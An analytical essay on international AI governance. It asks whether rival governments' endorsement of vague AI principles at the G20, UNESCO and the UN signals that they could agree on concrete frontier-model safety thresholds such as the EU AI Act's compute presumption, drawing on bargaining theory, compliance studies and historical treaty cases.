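# What rival governments' endorsement of vague AI principles shows about feasible agreement

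## AI principles, safety thresholds and the question between them

An AI principle is a general statement of how people should build or use artificial intelligence, with no test for whether anyone has met it. In June 2019, ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, endorsed a set of such principles. One principle, in the annex to the ministers' statement, is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" (G20, 2019).

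A frontier safety threshold, unlike a principle, states a level of computing power, capability or behaviour at which a developer or government must act, for instance by adding safeguards or stopping. The European Union's AI Act includes one. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten trillion trillion) is powerful enough to need special care. The developer must then test the model by standard methods and reduce the risks it finds, or face a fine.

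Governments with opposed political systems have endorsed AI principles several times since 2019, at the G20, at UNESCO and in the UN General Assembly. None of those texts sets a safety threshold. It is unclear whether agreement on principles can lead to agreement on thresholds, or whether these governments could agree only because the principles were vague.

### What a threshold adds

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help a trained chemist with some of the steps in making a nerve agent. One government calls the model safe, because the help is partial and the chemist could have found it in a library. Another calls it unsafe. Both can cite the 2019 principle in support, and neither has violated it, because it calls for systems that "do not pose unreasonable safety risk" without defining "unreasonable".

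The AI Act leaves less room for that argument by supplying a definition, a measurement, a duty and a consequence. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" that includes any model with "high impact capabilities". That phrase alone would be little more precise than "safe", so the article adds a measurement. The law presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. A developer can count these at least roughly, and so can an inspector with the records.

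*Article 55*, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the developer to evaluate the model under standardised protocols, carry out and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets the fine for non-compliance at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The G20 principle has no corresponding measurement or fine. The closest it comes to a duty is advising those who build and run AI to manage risk "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act".

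The difference is still one of degree. Article 55 requires a developer to test its model and mitigate risks, but it sets no score that the model must reach, and it asks for an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, a word about as vague as "safe". Computing power is also only a stand-in for the model's capabilities, which are what worry governments. Better algorithms can get more capability out of the same number of operations, so Article 51 empowers the Commission to amend the threshold. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10^25 line as "currently under review".

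Unlike the G20, UNESCO and the General Assembly, the EU also has authority over the developers that its rule binds. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. Even so, the rules became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began to apply, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Act is good evidence that lawmakers can write a threshold, but much weaker evidence that rival governments with no common court could agree on one.

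The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In its published answers on the Act, the European Commission says that the models it targets are among the most advanced "at that point in time", that it expects the list to change, and that a handful of companies develop them. The threshold of 10^25 operations reflects this narrow aim. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that can generate language as "general-purpose" from 10^23 operations, a hundred times lower. A small group of developers is easier to monitor than a large one, but most of these developers are in the United States and China, so the burden of any frontier threshold would fall heavily on the two governments with the most reason to suspect each other.

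### Soft law, consensus and recorded votes

The shared AI principles are soft law, meaning agreed international texts that create no legal obligation. The G20 took its 2019 wording from the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) of the OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, most of them wealthy democracies. OECD "Recommendations" are not legally binding, unlike its "Decisions", which bind every member that does not abstain. Recommendations do "represent a political commitment", and governments are expected to do their best to follow them. A government that ignores soft law may be embarrassed, and other governments may hold its own words against it, but it can't be taken to court.

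The choice of forum can also affect who accepts a text. Agence Europe counted 42 signatories when the OECD adopted its principles on 22 May 2019, including the United States but not China. Less than three weeks later, China joined the G20 statement, which incorporated the OECD's principles and labelled them "non-binding". China's absence in May has limited significance because it is not an OECD member, although six other non-members did sign.

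A body adopts a text by consensus when the chair declares it adopted without a vote because no state objects. UN lawyers, whose opinions appear in a note the UN Secretariat wrote for the organisation's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), define consensus as the absence of a formal objection. It does not require unanimity, and a delegation can join a consensus while stating reservations about the substance. In the weakest form, adoption "without a vote", delegations may "not consider themselves too closely associated with the adopted text". A delegation that says nothing still counts as having taken part. Consensus also adds no legal force, so a recommendation that everyone accepts is still a recommendation.

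The commission's 1973 report, for example, recorded a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous. African governments then told another UN body that there had been no consensus on one paragraph, because they had entered reservations about it and still held them. In 1987 France let a draft convention on bills of exchange go forward by consensus, but asked for the record to show its view that the text had shortcomings that would discourage states from joining.

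A recorded vote is more informative than adoption without a vote because it shows whether each state voted yes, voted no or abstained. Under the General Assembly's rules, any member can insist on one. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference whose rules required consensus. Days later, according to *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*, the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. That leaves 13 of the 193 members that cast no vote.

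The same episode suggests that silence means different things in different bodies. The G20 works by consensus, so a member that keeps quiet gives up a chance to block the text. In the General Assembly, a government that dislikes a resolution most states want can only force a vote and lose it, so it may reasonably decide that standing in a minority of three is not worth the trouble.

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI without a vote in March 2024. Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence*, reported that this meant "the support of all 193" member nations. Her figures show only that 124 governments backed the text, with the United States as sponsor and 123 countries as co-sponsors, and that the other 69 did not object. Some of those 69 may well have approved, since American officials said they had spent months negotiating with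 more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, but the manner of adoption doesn't show whether they did.

UN News' *193 countries adopt first-ever global agreement on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes a recommendation that UNESCO's members adopted in November 2021. These 193 countries differ from the UN's 193 members. The United States was outside UNESCO from the end of 2018 until 2023, while UNESCO's members included Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue, which are not members of the UN. UNESCO asks its members to report regularly on what they have done, but lets each apply the text at its own level.

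### The three bodies and their texts

The most recent of the main texts is the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ministers agreed in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September. It covers emerging technologies in general, and its commitments open with "We aim to". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) announced the outcome as a consensus and quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it "no small feat". China and Russia both sent delegations. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) that China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, held talks there with the heads of the American and Russian delegations.

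| Body | Year | Text | Legal status | Rival governments that took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 2019 | AI Principles | Soft law | United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia |
| UNESCO | 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Soft law, with regular reporting | China, Russia, Saudi Arabia; the United States was not a member |
| UN General Assembly | 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Soft law | United States as sponsor; Russia and China in the negotiations; Saudi Arabia did not object |
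| G20 | 2026 | Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies | Soft law | United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia |

### What divides rival regimes

Rival regimes are governments that have opposed political systems, compete with each other for power, or both. The United States and China fit both descriptions. The United States and Saudi Arabia are long-standing security partners that differ mainly in how they are governed. The term "rival" therefore covers at least three obstacles to agreement.

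Political values are a government's views about what is right, such as whether the state may use AI to watch its citizens or which opinions a chatbot may express. Strategic interests are what a government stands to gain or lose. A limit on training computation could greatly harm a country with frontier developers while hardly affecting a country without any, whatever the two think about surveillance. At Chapel Hill, Jiang argued that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards, Yicai reported, while the principles agreed there refer to "voluntary, market-driven, and industry-led standards". Whoever writes technical standards can favour their own companies, so this difference seems at least partly to be one of interest.

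Distrust is a separate obstacle from conflicting values or interests. Two governments may want the same rule for the same reasons, and both stand to benefit from it, yet each may still refuse because it expects the other to cheat. The usual remedy is verification, which lets each government check that the other is keeping the agreement but does not resolve a clash of values.

Similar political systems do not guarantee agreement either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. The US government opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Part of the disagreement is factual. President Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", while the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other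 signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

The distinction matters because principles and thresholds probably face these obstacles to different degrees. A statement that AI should be safe requires almost nothing of a signatory and gives it nothing to cheat on, so the main difficulty is a difference in values, which governments can get round by leaving words undefined. A limit of 10^25 operations involves little ideology, but it would take developers time and money to comply, and a government that broke it in secret might gain an advantage. If so, a shared principle is weaker evidence that a threshold is feasible than it appears to be, because the signatories have not yet faced the obstacles that a threshold would raise. This is only reasoning about incentives, and the history of other agreements could count against it.

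### The question and four explanations

Did these governments manage to endorse the same AI principles because they left the principles undefined? And can such a consensus extend to concrete safety thresholds for frontier models? The answer to the second question depends a good deal on why they endorsed the principles, and there are four possible explanations.

- Hidden disagreement: each government read its own meaning into the words, and the text held together because nobody had to say which meaning was correct.
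- Real shared interest: the governments want some of the same things from AI, such as systems that do not fail dangerously, and the principles record this.
- Costless reputation: endorsement made a government look responsible and committed it to nothing that it would mind doing.
- The wish to shape the text: a government took part so as to get its preferred wording in, or to keep out wording that others might later use against it.

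A government may have signed for more than one of these reasons, and Saudi Arabia and the United States may have signed for different ones. Each reason leads to different expectations about thresholds. A shared interest should survive an attempt to define terms, whereas that attempt would reveal a hidden disagreement. A government that signed for its reputation should lose enthusiasm once the text requires it to give something up. One that signed to shape the text would probably join talks on thresholds too, but its presence would not show that it wanted them to succeed.

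## Why rivals can sign the same undefined words: theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for agreement among people who disagree about the reasons for it or about what it implies. Sometimes people accept an abstract principle without agreeing on how it applies. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but that does not settle whether euthanasia is murder. At other times people accept a particular rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Two town councillors may both vote for a 30 km/h limit outside a school, one to protect children and the other to cut noise.

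Governments that endorse an AI principle agree on an abstraction but not on how to apply it. They could also agree on a particular rule, such as a frontier safety threshold, without agreeing on the reasons for it. Because they can reach either kind of agreement without the other, success with principles is not partial progress toward a threshold.

### Agreement on words and agreement on rules

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, was mostly interested in agreement on particulars. He described how people in legal disputes settle on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation for it without taking up fundamental principles. Judges who cannot agree on a theory of equality can still agree on who wins the case. When an abstraction divides them, "they move to a level of greater particularity". He regarded this as a source of social stability and a way for people with different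 beliefs to show each other respect.

Sunstein's account is mildly encouraging for compute thresholds. Suppose the United States and China both considered a rule that developers must add safeguards to any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. One government might want the rule because it fears terrorists with biological weapons, the other because it fears systems that its officials cannot control. Neither would have to accept the other's reason or political philosophy. On this account, governments that disagree about what "human-centred" AI means might do better to drop the phrase and discuss the rule.

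The analogy with courts is limited, though. A court has to decide the case in front of it, and the state will enforce the decision, whereas governments can leave without an agreement and must themselves enforce any they reach. A government that accepts a threshold is also restricting its own companies and perhaps its own army, while judges usually aren't affected by their own rulings.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, but to researchers rather than states. They wanted people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with people worried about much more capable future systems. They thought the idea suited cases where a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support more caution in publishing AI research, the first because criminals might exploit the results and the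 second because developing advanced AI in the open carries long-term risks.

Stix and Maas also listed the drawbacks. An agreement of this kind may be brittle, because nobody has examined the underlying disagreement and so nobody knows which future question will break the agreement. It is a stopgap, and settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led both parties to prefer another. The third drawback is the most relevant to AI principles. A sloppy agreement may stop at a value, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", and never reach a policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They called this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because the parties find it harder to argue openly about the principle and still have no policy.

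The G20's "robust, secure and safe" looks very much like the outcome they warned against. Their objections probably apply to governments better than their optimism does. Researchers gain influence by presenting a united front and lose little if the other camp changes its mind, but a government that restricts its developers while a rival cheats could lose a lot.

### Rawls and the human rights drafting of 1947–48

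The philosopher John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, which he called overlapping consensus. In it, followers of different and apparently inconsistent doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she believes forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he believes the state should stay out of religion. According to Stix and Maas, other scholars have proposed overlapping consensus as a basis for global cooperation on AI across cultures.

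In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls contrasted overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only as long as the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep to the principles even if their own side became dominant. An endorsement at the G20 does not show which kind of agreement the governments have reached. The difference would show if one country gained a clear lead in AI and could profit by ignoring the principle. Rawls was also writing about citizens who share a constitution and live under the same courts, so it is doubtful how much of his idea applies to rival states.

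A better-known precedent comes from the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1947 and 1948. In *Man and the State* (1951), quoted in Angelus News' *How a Catholic thinker made human rights universal*, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting on the rights of man where someone was astonished that supporters of "violently opposed ideologies" had agreed on a draft list. The supporters replied that "we agree on these rights provided we are not asked why." Maritain used the story to distinguish theoretical from practical agreement. He hoped for practical agreement, which he described, in a quotation given by Catholic Herald, as "the affirmation of the same set of convictions concerning action".

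The history is more complicated than the story. UNESCO had surveyed thinkers about human rights during those two years, and in 1949 it published a volume of the responses with an introduction by Maritain. The anthropologist Mark Goodale searched archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston, and reports in *Letters to the Contrary* that the volume contained 30 responses to the survey and that he found 22 more, along with letters from people who refused on principle to answer. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that "we are finished with the era of passing general resolutions". The volume also left out a statement by the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, which the journal *American Anthropologist* had already published in late 1947 in the name of the American Anthropological Association's executive board.

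Goodale concludes that the survey can't plausibly show that human rights are universal, though some later scholars believed it did. Its respondents were also individuals, not governments. When governments voted on the Declaration in December 1948, the most opposed ideologies did not fully agree. Forty-eight governments voted for it and none against, but eight abstained, including the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia.

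The Declaration is also an awkward precedent for thresholds. Its drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on the reasons, like the judges in Sunstein's example. But for many of those rights, such as the right to an adequate standard of living, they also set no test for whether a state had honoured them. A frontier safety threshold could leave out the reasons, but it has to specify how it applies in at least some cases.

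### Constructive ambiguity and acceptable ranges

Negotiators often leave out the applications on purpose. Constructive ambiguity, the deliberate use of wording that each party can read in its own way so that all can sign, is an ordinary professional skill. Sue Biniaz, the US State Department's top environmental lawyer for more than 25 years, wrote a paper on punctuation "and 30 other ways" in which climate negotiators have resolved their differences (Bellinger 2016, *Climate Change Agreements*).

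*The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) sorts flexible wording into three techniques, using the example of a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical. Negotiators can make the duty vague by replacing the figure with "substantial quantities", make it optional by writing that states "shall make efforts to" destroy 1,000 tons, or add a caveat that it applies only if it is consistent with national security. After any of these changes, a state that destroys 500 tons can argue that it has complied. A qualifier such as "where appropriate" in an AI text works like the caveat, because it lets the signatory decide when the commitment applies.

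A simple bargaining model helps show why such wording attracts signatures. Suppose every possible rule for frontier models falls on a scale of strictness from 0, where developers have no duties, to 10, where they must stop training such models. Each government has an acceptable range, which consists of the rules it prefers to no agreement. Government A accepts anything from 0 to 3, and Government B accepts anything from 5 to 8. B rejects rules below 5 because they would restrict its own developers in exchange for very little restraint by A.

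No single number suits both governments, since A will accept at most 3 and B requires at least 5. But both can sign a text that calls for "appropriate safeguards", which a reader could place anywhere from 1 to 9, because A reads it as a 2 and B reads it as a 6. This works only because neither expects anyone to impose the other's reading. If a court were going to interpret the text, A would have to consider that the court might read it as a 6.

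Now suppose A's range had been 0 to 6. The ranges would overlap, and both governments would accept any number from 5 to 6. They would still have signed the vague text, because it would suit them as it did before. Someone who saw only the signatures could not tell whether the ranges overlapped.

The vague text also fails to restrain A, which might be B's main reason for wanting a threshold. B could have applied its own reading of 6 at home without any agreement. A and B have gained shared wording, which may have other uses but does not narrow the gap between 3 and 5.

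The model leaves out a lot. Real negotiations cover several issues at once, so A might accept a 5 if B offered trade concessions or access to computer chips. Acceptable ranges can also change. A serious accident might move A's range upwards, and better verification might widen B's by making A's promises more credible. More parties usually make a single number harder to find, because one government that won't go above 2 rules out every higher number. This suggests a frontier threshold would be easier to agree on among the few states that host frontier developers than among all 193 members of the UN, although those few also have the most at stake.

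### How much a signature reveals

A signature is still some evidence that a government is willing to go further, but that evidence is weaker the more likely an unwilling government would have been to sign too.

Suppose that, before seeing any signature, an observer gives a government a 30% chance of being willing to accept a binding frontier threshold. Suppose also that a willing government would sign a vague text 98% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time. These figures, like the others in this example, are illustrative and not estimates. Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 would be willing and 294 of those would sign. The other 700 would be unwilling, but 630 of them would sign too. So among the 924 signatories, 294 would be willing, or about 32%. In the notation of Bayes' rule, with W for "willing" and S for "signs":

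P(W | S) = (0.98 × 0.30) / (0.98 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.294 / 0.924 ≈ 0.32

The signature has raised the observer's estimate of the chance that the government is willing from 30% to 32%. A refusal would have been much more informative. It would have lowered the estimate to about 8%, because only 6 of the 76 governments that would refuse are willing.

The result is very different for a threshold with verification. Suppose a willing government would sign 70% of the time, since it might dislike the particular number, and an unwilling government would sign 5% of the time, perhaps because it misjudged the costs or planned to withdraw. A signature then raises the probability that the government is willing from 30% to about 86%.

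| What the government does | Chance if willing | Chance if unwilling | Chance that it is willing, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a vague text | 98% | 90% | about 32% |
| Refuses a vague text | 2% | 10% | about 8% |
| Signs a verified threshold | 70% | 5% | about 86% |
| Refuses a verified threshold | 30% | 95% | about 12% |

The ratio of the first two percentages in each row matters most. It is 98 to 90, barely more than 1, for a vague text and 14 to 1 for a verified threshold.

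Repeated signatures add little evidence that a government is willing. If a government signed four vague texts, and each signature were independent evidence, the chance that it is willing would rise to about 38%. The signatures are not independent, because whatever led an unwilling government to sign at the G20 probably led it to sign at the UN too, so the figure would be lower. An agreement also needs at least two willing governments. If each government's willingness were independent of the other's, a vague text signed by both would raise the chance that both are willing from 9% to about 10%, and they might still want different numbers.

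The 90% estimate may be too high. If an unwilling government would sign only half the time, a signature would raise the 30% substantially, to about 46%. The estimate should be lower where a government could have blocked the text, as at the G20, than where refusing would have left it conspicuously alone, so a signature is stronger evidence in the first case. Nobody has measured it, but a figure near 90% seems reasonable for a non-binding statement that AI should be safe, because a government probably has little to gain by refusing.

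### Bargaining over a rule that someone must enforce

The model of acceptable ranges leaves out cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon argued that states almost always face a bargaining problem first, because there are many ways to write an agreement and they prefer different ones. They then face an enforcement problem, because each may gain by breaking the agreement they choose. He noted that each side's "bottom line" is typically private, so states can bluff about it. This is one reason outsiders find acceptable ranges so hard to observe.

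In Fearon's model, two states bargain over deals on a line from 0 to 1. A deal at point *z* gives one state a benefit of *z* in each period and the other a benefit of 1 − *z*. Once they have chosen a deal, each can keep it or cheat. If either state catches the other cheating, cooperation ends for good. A deal will hold if, for each state,

*r* × Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *v*)]

Here *v* is the state's own benefit from the deal, *a* is what it gains per period by cheating while the other side complies, and *c* is what it loses per period without cooperation. Δ is the time that side takes to detect cheating and respond, and *r* is the state's discount rate. Deals are easier to sustain when detection is fast, cheating gains little, having no deal does a lot of harm, and governments care about the future.

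Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 1.5, *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.5 per year, which describes rather impatient governments. An even deal, which gives each side 0.5, will hold if each can detect cheating within about 17 months. A lopsided deal, which gives one side 0.9 and the other 0.1, needs detection within about 9 months, because the disadvantaged state has more reason to cheat. A threshold on training computation would likewise need better verification if it hurt one country's developers much more than the other's.

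If neither side expects any deal to be enforceable, by Fearon's reasoning neither has an incentive to bargain seriously. Each side can hold out forever, or concede at once with no intention of complying. Rival governments may have agreed quickly on AI principles because they never expected to enforce them.

Fearon's main result was that caring about the future also makes bargaining harder. A state that expects to live with a deal for decades has more reason to hold out for a better one. Suppose the two possible deals are *x* and *y*, and *r* is the discount rate. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is (*x* − *y*) / {*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]}. With deals at 0.7 and 0.3 and both costs at 0.5, the delay is about six months when *r* is 0.5, and five years when *r* is 0.05, as it might be for patient governments.

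A vague text avoids this delay because each government can apply its own reading, so the gap between *x* and *y* almost disappears and there is little to gain by holding out. A numerical threshold brings the gap back, so how fast governments agreed on principles is a poor guide to how fast they could agree on a number. Governments sometimes argue for weeks over wording that binds nobody, which this simple version of the model does not predict. They probably do so because they expect someone to quote the wording in a later negotiation where more is at stake.

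### Shallow agreements are easy to keep

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a strong reason to doubt that governments would prove a shared interest by behaving in line with the AI principles. The paper replied to a group of scholars it called the "managerial school", who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. These scholars argued that when states fail to comply, the causes are usually unclear wording, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and the remedy is consultation and help, not punishment.

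Downs and his co-authors compared this to a school board member whose district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a rival district that still supports music, and hears about the same small number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, and according to Downs, most treaties require "only modest departures from what they would have done" anyway. Downs and his co-authors call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation.

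Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger punishments. In Downs and colleagues' tariff example, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even the threat of ending cooperation permanently supports a cut of only about 37%. The history of trade rules fits this pattern. When governments accepted more demanding commitments in the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization, they also made retaliation against violators much more automatic.

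Downs and colleagues have less clear evidence from arms control. The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole category of missiles, and the START agreement cut strategic warheads by about 40%, without provisions for punishment. They answer that the Soviet political system was ending, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. That may be right, but it makes their theory harder to refute, because judging an agreement's depth always depends on a guess about what would have happened without it.

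AI principles are very shallow by this measure, so later compliance would be weak evidence that a government would accept a costly rule.

However, an agreement can be precise without being deep. The SALT II agreement of 1979 set exact limits on launchers and bombers, yet allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Rivals could similarly agree on a frontier threshold of 10^30 operations, a hundred thousand times the EU's figure, which would be concrete but might restrain nobody for years. So agreeing on a number would not by itself show that rivals can restrain each other.

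A numerical limit does not prevent cheating either. The Washington Naval Treaty, which the major naval powers signed after the First World War, left terms such as "fortification" undefined, and Japan exploited this on its Pacific islands. But the treaty also limited battle cruisers converted into aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, and two American ships came closer to 36,000. The limit helped others recognise a violation if someone could measure the ship's tonnage.

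### What flexible wording does to behaviour

A vague commitment might still be better than none. Negotiators commonly assume so, and Linos and Pegram tested this on the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN text on how countries should design national human rights institutions. These institutions are independent agencies that investigate abuses and advise on laws.

Such tests are usually very hard because states save firm wording for things they would do anyway. The Paris Principles are unusual in that states hardly drafted them. A working group of four people from the human rights institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines wrote the text behind the scenes at a three-day workshop in 1991, and the meeting adopted it without debate on the last day. The UN General Assembly endorsed it unchanged two years later, without a vote. It was largely an accident which safeguards got a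 firm "shall", which got a "may" or a similarly flexible phrase, and which were left out. Experts later rated the firmly and flexibly worded safeguards as almost equally difficult to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a five-point scale.

Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions of 107 countries had. Authoritarian states that set up an institution after the workshop had an estimated 0.81 probability of adopting a firmly worded safeguard, against 0.42 for one that the text omitted. For democracies, the figures were 0.73 and 0.60. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving a safeguard out of the text. The probability of including a flexibly worded safeguard was 0.64 for authoritarian states that created institutions before the workshop and 0.44 for those that did so afterward.

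Linos and Pegram suggest that a government that wants to look compliant without doing much shifts effort from everything else to whatever outsiders can easily check. Their case studies are consistent with this: campaigners used the firm wording to press politicians for more safeguards, while politicians used the flexible wording to justify leaving safeguards out.

These findings support firm wording more than vague wording, and they suggest that even soft law can influence authoritarian governments if it is specific. I would put less weight on the fall from 0.64 to 0.44, since it compares different countries at different times. The study measured how governments designed institutions on paper, not how well those institutions protected anyone. It also offers little evidence on whether rivals would agree to firm wording. The Paris text contained firm wording because a few experts wrote it quickly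 while most governments were not paying attention, which is unlikely to happen with a limit on frontier AI.

### The case for vague texts

Supporters of vague texts can accept most of this and still defend them, because their claim is about a text's later effects rather than what signing it shows. A government that was unwilling in 2019 may become willing after years of meetings, and those meetings may not have happened without a text everyone could sign.

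Governments that have endorsed a principle have a reason to keep meeting about it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states have both added AI to the agendas of existing bodies and created new ones to deal with it. Officials who meet there may learn what their counterparts mean by "risk" or "evaluation", and they need that shared vocabulary before they can argue sensibly about a number. Regular contact could also help each side estimate what terms the other would accept. Campaigners and other governments can later quote the principle to a government that ignores it.

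Each of these benefits has a limit. Natorski also finds that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and implementing soft law, so a government that dislikes thresholds can try to keep them off the agenda of the forum it helped to create. If Fearon is right, a durable forum may encourage governments to bargain harder as well as to cooperate. The experience of the Paris Principles suggests that campaigners can apply pressure more easily with a specific commitment than with a vague one.

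A forum can also become a substitute for action. *Deflective Cooperation*, an article on Cold War conventional arms control, explains some weak institutions as face-saving compromises that states create when they are under social pressure to build an institution but still disagree about whether it is worth having. An AI forum created this way might meet for years without getting closer to agreeing on a threshold.

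Theory alone can't show which of these effects is larger. It would help to study a forum where governments began with undefined principles and later tried to define them. Some earlier treaties did move from general aims to numerical commitments, but we can't treat them as typical without knowing how many other vague texts never became more specific.

### What the four explanations predict

All four explanations of endorsement predict that a government will sign a vague text, so its signature does not show which one applies. Their predictions differ on what the government will do when somebody proposes a definition, a burdensome obligation or a means of verification.

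| Explanation | When someone proposes a definition | When someone proposes a verified threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden disagreement | Governments offer conflicting definitions, or add qualifiers at the disputed points | They reject any single number, even with good verification, unless their acceptable ranges change |
| Real shared interest | They accept a definition, or argue within a fairly narrow range | They accept some number if they trust the verification and the costs are bearable |
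| Costless reputation | They accept it if it costs nothing, and otherwise prefer to keep the general wording | Support falls as the cost rises, and they offer no number of their own |
| The wish to shape the text | They work hard on the drafting, to insert their own terms or remove a rival's | They join the talks, but may do so to weaken the threshold or block it |

A government may resist a definition because it privately disagrees with the other signatories, or because it signed only to improve its reputation without committing itself to anything. These two motives are easy to confuse. A government with a real but different view of safety should be able to say what rule it would accept, and might already apply such a rule at home. One that signed for its reputation has no particular rule in mind and should be content to leave the text as it is. It should also care more about well-publicized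 texts than obscure ones.

Shared interest is hard to establish because distrust alone can make rival governments refuse a threshold they both want. A refusal is evidence against shared interest only if the proposal included verification that both had reason to trust. The clearest evidence of shared interest would be a government accepting a burdensome safety rule for its own developers before any rival has agreed to do the same.

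A government that wants to shape the text should leave traces in the drafting record, such as proposed amendments, deleted phrases and statements about how it interprets what remains. It may be among the most active negotiators and still vote against the result if it loses the argument over wording. A government that signed only for its reputation would have little reason to work on the wording.

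## The G20 texts of 2019 and 2026

The G20 has agreed two sets of principles that bear on AI. In June 2019 its ministers endorsed "trustworthy" AI, in wording they took from the OECD. In September 2026 they endorsed the Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to promote innovation and regulate sparingly. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were in power both times, so the texts do not differ because of new leaders in those three countries.

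### What the G20 copied from the OECD

Six G20 countries (China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) had not joined the OECD Recommendation when the G20 took up its wording. As the ministers gathered in Tsukuba, Japan, The Japan Times reported that attention was on whether they could agree on the OECD's guidelines, and they did so within two days.

The annex that the G20 (2019) attached to the ministers' statement contains five principles for those who build or use AI and five recommendations for governments. Each clause matches its counterpart in the OECD text except for spelling and punctuation. The G20 kept even the most sensitive wording. Clause 1.2 of both texts calls on "AI actors" to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", including privacy, non-discrimination and labour rights. Clause 2.5 recommends that governments work together "in the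 OECD", to which neither China nor Russia belongs.

The ministers changed only the material around the clauses.

| Element | OECD Recommendation | G20 annex and statement |
|---|---|---|
| Five principles | Governments that join should "promote and implement" them | The G20 "supports" them |
| Five recommendations to governments | Governments that join should "implement" them | The G20 "takes note of" them |
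| Definitions | Five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors" | None |
| Follow-up | A committee monitors implementation and reports within five years | None |

In diplomatic usage, "take note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The G20 therefore supported the principles for people who build and use AI, but stayed neutral on the recommendations addressed to governments. In their covering statement, the G20 ministers said they were "guided by" the principles and called the recommendations guidance "for consideration by policy makers". The statement's section on AI repeats the five headings, including "human-centered values and fairness", but human rights and democratic values appear only in the annex.

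The missing definitions may also matter. The OECD's definition of AI actors includes organisations that deploy or operate AI, which would cover a police force that runs facial recognition. The G20 annex uses the term without defining it, so a government could more easily argue that the clause on rights applies only to companies. Ministers may have left the definitions out just to keep the annex short.

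OECD (2024), a report to the organisation's ministers, assessed how governments had implemented the Recommendation. The OECD also revised the Recommendation in May 2024, as recorded in AGORA's *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*. The annex did not require the six G20 countries outside the Recommendation to account for what they had done in a comparable way.

The annex contains nine qualifiers, such as "appropriate to the context" and "as appropriate", and all nine come from the OECD text. More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to prepare that text, and most of the governments that adopted it were democracies. The wording was loose before China and Russia had to accept it, and the G20 weakened only the commitment to it. This complicates the idea that rivals reach agreement by weakening a text until everyone can sign.

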